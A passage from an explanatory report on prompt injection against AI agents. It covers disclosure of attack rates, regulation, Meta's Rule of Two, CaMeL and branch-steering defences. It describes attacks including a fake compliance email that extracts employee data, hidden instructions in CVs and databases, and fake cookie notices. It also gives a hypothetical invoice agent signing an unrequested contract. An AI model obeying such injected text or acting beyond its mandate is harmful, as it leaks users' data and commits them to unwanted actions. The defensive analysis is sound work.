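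Disclosure has improved since then. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 card. Attacks typed directly to the model rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Anthropic has kept reporting injection tests, including in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note about its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a prompt injection test with no successful attacks.

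A numerical limit would be of little use without a standard test. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.5% to 63%, depending on what the testers counted, so a developer required to stay below 1% could choose a test that its model would pass. Android avoids this problem by specifying how testers should search for the best fake before they take measurements. VentureBeat found no shared method of this kind for prompt injection.

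### Official guidance and the law

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives design advice but sets no numerical reliability target. David C, writing for the centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into misusing powers that they themselves lack. He advises developers to treat any tool the model can call as if an attacker had direct access to it. He also endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While reading a stranger's email, for example, an assistant would lose access to any tool the stranger couldn't use.

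In the United States, CAISI has published methods for testing whether attackers can hijack agents. These methods help developers measure the risk but don't define an acceptable result. CAISI also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which may eventually produce a common test.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty. Article 15 requires systems classed as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Systems that screen job applicants are in this class, so the duty would cover David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction, but it wouldn't normally cover an ordinary email assistant. The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. It doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate in either case.

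A flexible standard can adapt to different uses, and a fixed percentage would soon be out of date. But without a number in the law, two companies could test the same agent, get the same result and disagree about whether it was good enough.

### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its main response was to find and fix attacks quickly. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent, using a simulator to test how the agent would react to each attack. It then trained the agent against the attacks that worked, hoping to release the improved version before criminals discovered them.

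OpenAI's later guidance puts more weight on containing the damage. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use to deceive one another. One email posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. OpenAI says filters don't usually catch such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

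OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

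OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to work out an agent's "maximum completed effect". This is the most serious thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In the formula for a reliability target, it corresponds to the largest damage per successful attack. The guide sets no limit on the attack success rate.

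A spending limit may not be enough. Suppose an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. No attacker is involved in this example, though an attacker could request the same renewal.

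### Has Opus 5 proved OpenAI wrong?

The Decoder takes the opposite view and suggests that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, after no attack succeeded in Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on. It also notes that without safeguards, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 0.93% compared with 3.7%. Layered safeguards may therefore be able to bring the rate close to zero even for models that are not the most resistant.

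One reply is that the test was too small to rule out a true rate of about 1%. Attackers also have methods that a filter checking web pages for hostile text wouldn't stop. For example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research in which one browser extension could take control of Anthropic's browser agent by faking a user's click.

OpenAI's position that the problem will never be fully solved also has a weakness, because it doesn't help developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has fully solved spam or card fraud, yet email and card payments are useful because providers keep both at tolerable levels. An attack success rate of 1 in 1,000 would not count as fully solved, but it could be good enough for an agent that only summarises public web pages.

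The two views are compatible. Anthropic's result suggests that skilled testers with 10 attempts per scenario will rarely succeed against one well-protected product, while OpenAI's point is that nobody can guarantee what the next attacker will do. Anthropic's result probably matters more for an agent that can cause only small losses. If an agent can transfer $1 million, even a much larger test would leave too much uncertainty, so its developer also needs to reduce the possible damage.

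### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. It says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them. Meta considers the rule necessary until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

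The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns data theft. Meta's third property also includes changing things, so it covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant when an attacker sends it a message asking for the contents of the inbox. The developer can block the attack in three ways. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the attacker's message may never reach it. If it works in a test account without private data, the inbox contains nothing worth stealing. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the attacker shouldn't receive the data.

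Each choice makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that ignores strangers can't handle enquiries from new customers, and one with no private data can do little of an email assistant's work. Restricting outgoing mail will often be the least disruptive option. Messages from trusted senders can also be hostile, because an attacker may have taken over a friend's or supplier's account.

An agent can change its permissions during a task. It could start by searching the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A hostile page could still influence what it does with those files, but the agent would have no way to send them out.

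An agent that follows the rule can still cause harm. Meta warns that the agent may repeat false information, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. An agent with no private data could also follow the rule and send spam to thousands of people. Meta admits that some desirable agents don't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

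### What one permission is worth

The email assistant that could send mail had a worst-case target of 1 successful attack in 100,000 attempts, based on damage of up to $100,000 and a limit of $1 in expected damage per attempt. Suppose the developer removes its permission to write to anyone outside an approved list. A hijacked assistant can still send a colleague a confusing or embarrassing message, which might cost $500, but it can't send a file to a stranger. The target therefore loosens to 1 in 500.

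The developer could instead let the assistant write to new addresses if the user approves. In Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If users stopped the same share of harmful emails, the requirement would barely change:

| Rule for outgoing mail | Required attack success rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send to anyone | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
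| Ask the user about new addresses | 1 in 86,400 | 259,000 |
| Send only to approved addresses | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

Removing the permission makes the requirement 200 times looser, so an ordinary budget can cover the test. Without safeguards, Opus 5 obeyed 1 in 500 of the replayed competition attacks, although an attacker who adapted to the assistant might succeed more often.

The $500 figure assumes that the assistant has no other way to send data out. If it can open web pages, an attacker could use hostile text to instruct it to put a file's contents into a web address that the attacker controls, and opening that address would deliver the data. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has written itself.

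### A planner that never reads the mail

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. It uses ordinary software to coordinate two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague. The software runs this program and gives the notes to a second, quarantined model with no access to tools, which summarises them. The software then puts the summary in the email without showing it to the planning model.

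If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, it may well mislead the quarantined model. But that model can only return text, and the program has no step that emails the accounts. The agent can take only actions that were in the plan before it read anything untrusted, a property researchers call control-flow integrity.

The software can also track where each piece of data came from and check it against a policy before using a tool. For example, a policy could block an email containing private data unless the recipient has permission to read it. This protects against attacks that change the data passing through the plan without changing the plan itself.

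If the software works correctly, no rewording of the hostile text can add an action to the plan. Unlike with a filter or a trained model, a developer doesn't need millions of test attacks to support this claim, but does need to check the software and the policies carefully.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL's security reduces the number of tasks it can complete, because many don't fit a plan written in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Later papers mostly report lower figures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policy checks turned on, and *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested an adapted version. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, code repositories and daily life.

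| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, cited by Tallam and Miller | 67% |
| AgentDojo with policy checks, *The LLMbda Calculus* | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| AgentDojo, adapted version, Ma and Schmid | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues | 0% |

Differences in models and settings probably explain much of the variation on AgentDojo. The zero has a clearer cause, which is that all of Li and colleagues' tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. For example, an agent might reach a checkout page and learn that it has to log in first. A person would just log in, but CaMeL can't add that step unless the planner anticipated it. Without a defence, the three commercial models in the main comparison completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks.

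Li and colleagues used fairly old models for that comparison, and stronger planners should do better. But even a stronger model can't plan for information it can't foresee. DRIFT, a more flexible design that checks changes to the plan as the agent works, completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the commercial models, while 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded.

CaMeL also stopped every attack in Li and colleagues' test, but that result means less because the agent completed no tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives a similar example from AgentDojo's banking tasks. A defence that decides at the start which tools the agent may use reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero, but also cut task completion from 87% to 25%. Unlike CaMeL, this defence relies on a model to judge which tools are needed, so its zero is a test result rather than a consequence of its design.

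Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice appearing or a browser already being open. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. This version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen as they worked.

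Developers can get some of the protection while giving up less of the agent's usefulness. In Ma and Schmid's own design, SecureClaw, the model can plan as it goes, but it sees only short summaries of protected data and reference numbers in place of the originals. Before the agent sends an email, a separate component approves the exact request. If hostile text makes the agent change the recipient afterwards, the approval becomes invalid, much as a European payment code works only for one amount and recipient. On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70% for an unprotected agent.

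### What a fixed plan leaves open

If a plan has branches, an attacker who can't add an action may still be able to influence which planned action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert contained a fake cookie notice. The plan told the agent to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

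*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded 88% of the time against this version of CaMeL, almost as often as against an ordinary agent. The paper's alternative, COBRA, decides in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks every web request the agent makes, rather than every click, because the same click could open a harmless page or confirm a bank transfer.

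COBRA blocked all the attacks in a set of 199 test cases and kept 97% of the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On four other benchmarks, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. However, it doesn't check whether the information an agent uses to choose a branch is true. If a user asks for the cheaper of two products and a page shows a false price, the agent may buy the wrong one while staying within its limits.

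The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the reading agent safely handled the instruction as data, but the coordinator then included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to the sending agent. The sending agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the outside email to its plan.

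They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. An attacker who knew about the gap could aim for it every time, so the difference between 0.2% and 0.0% matters. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

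CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so hostile text that the user pastes into it goes straight to the planner. Tallam and Miller suggest screening these requests, which would bring back the false alarms and misses of an ordinary filter. They also warn that an agent's behaviour can reveal secrets indirectly. If a program opens a web page once for every unit of a confidential number, the site's operator can learn the number by counting visits.

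False information in a summary is harder to prevent, because the agent may have done exactly what the user asked. Suppose an attacker sends an email claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. CaMeL prevents the email from triggering a payment, but the summary may still present the new account number as fact, and the user may pay the attacker. No rule about the agent's actions would stop this, since the user makes the payment. The agent could show who sent each claim and leave bank details out of its summaries, so that the user has to confirm them with the supplier.
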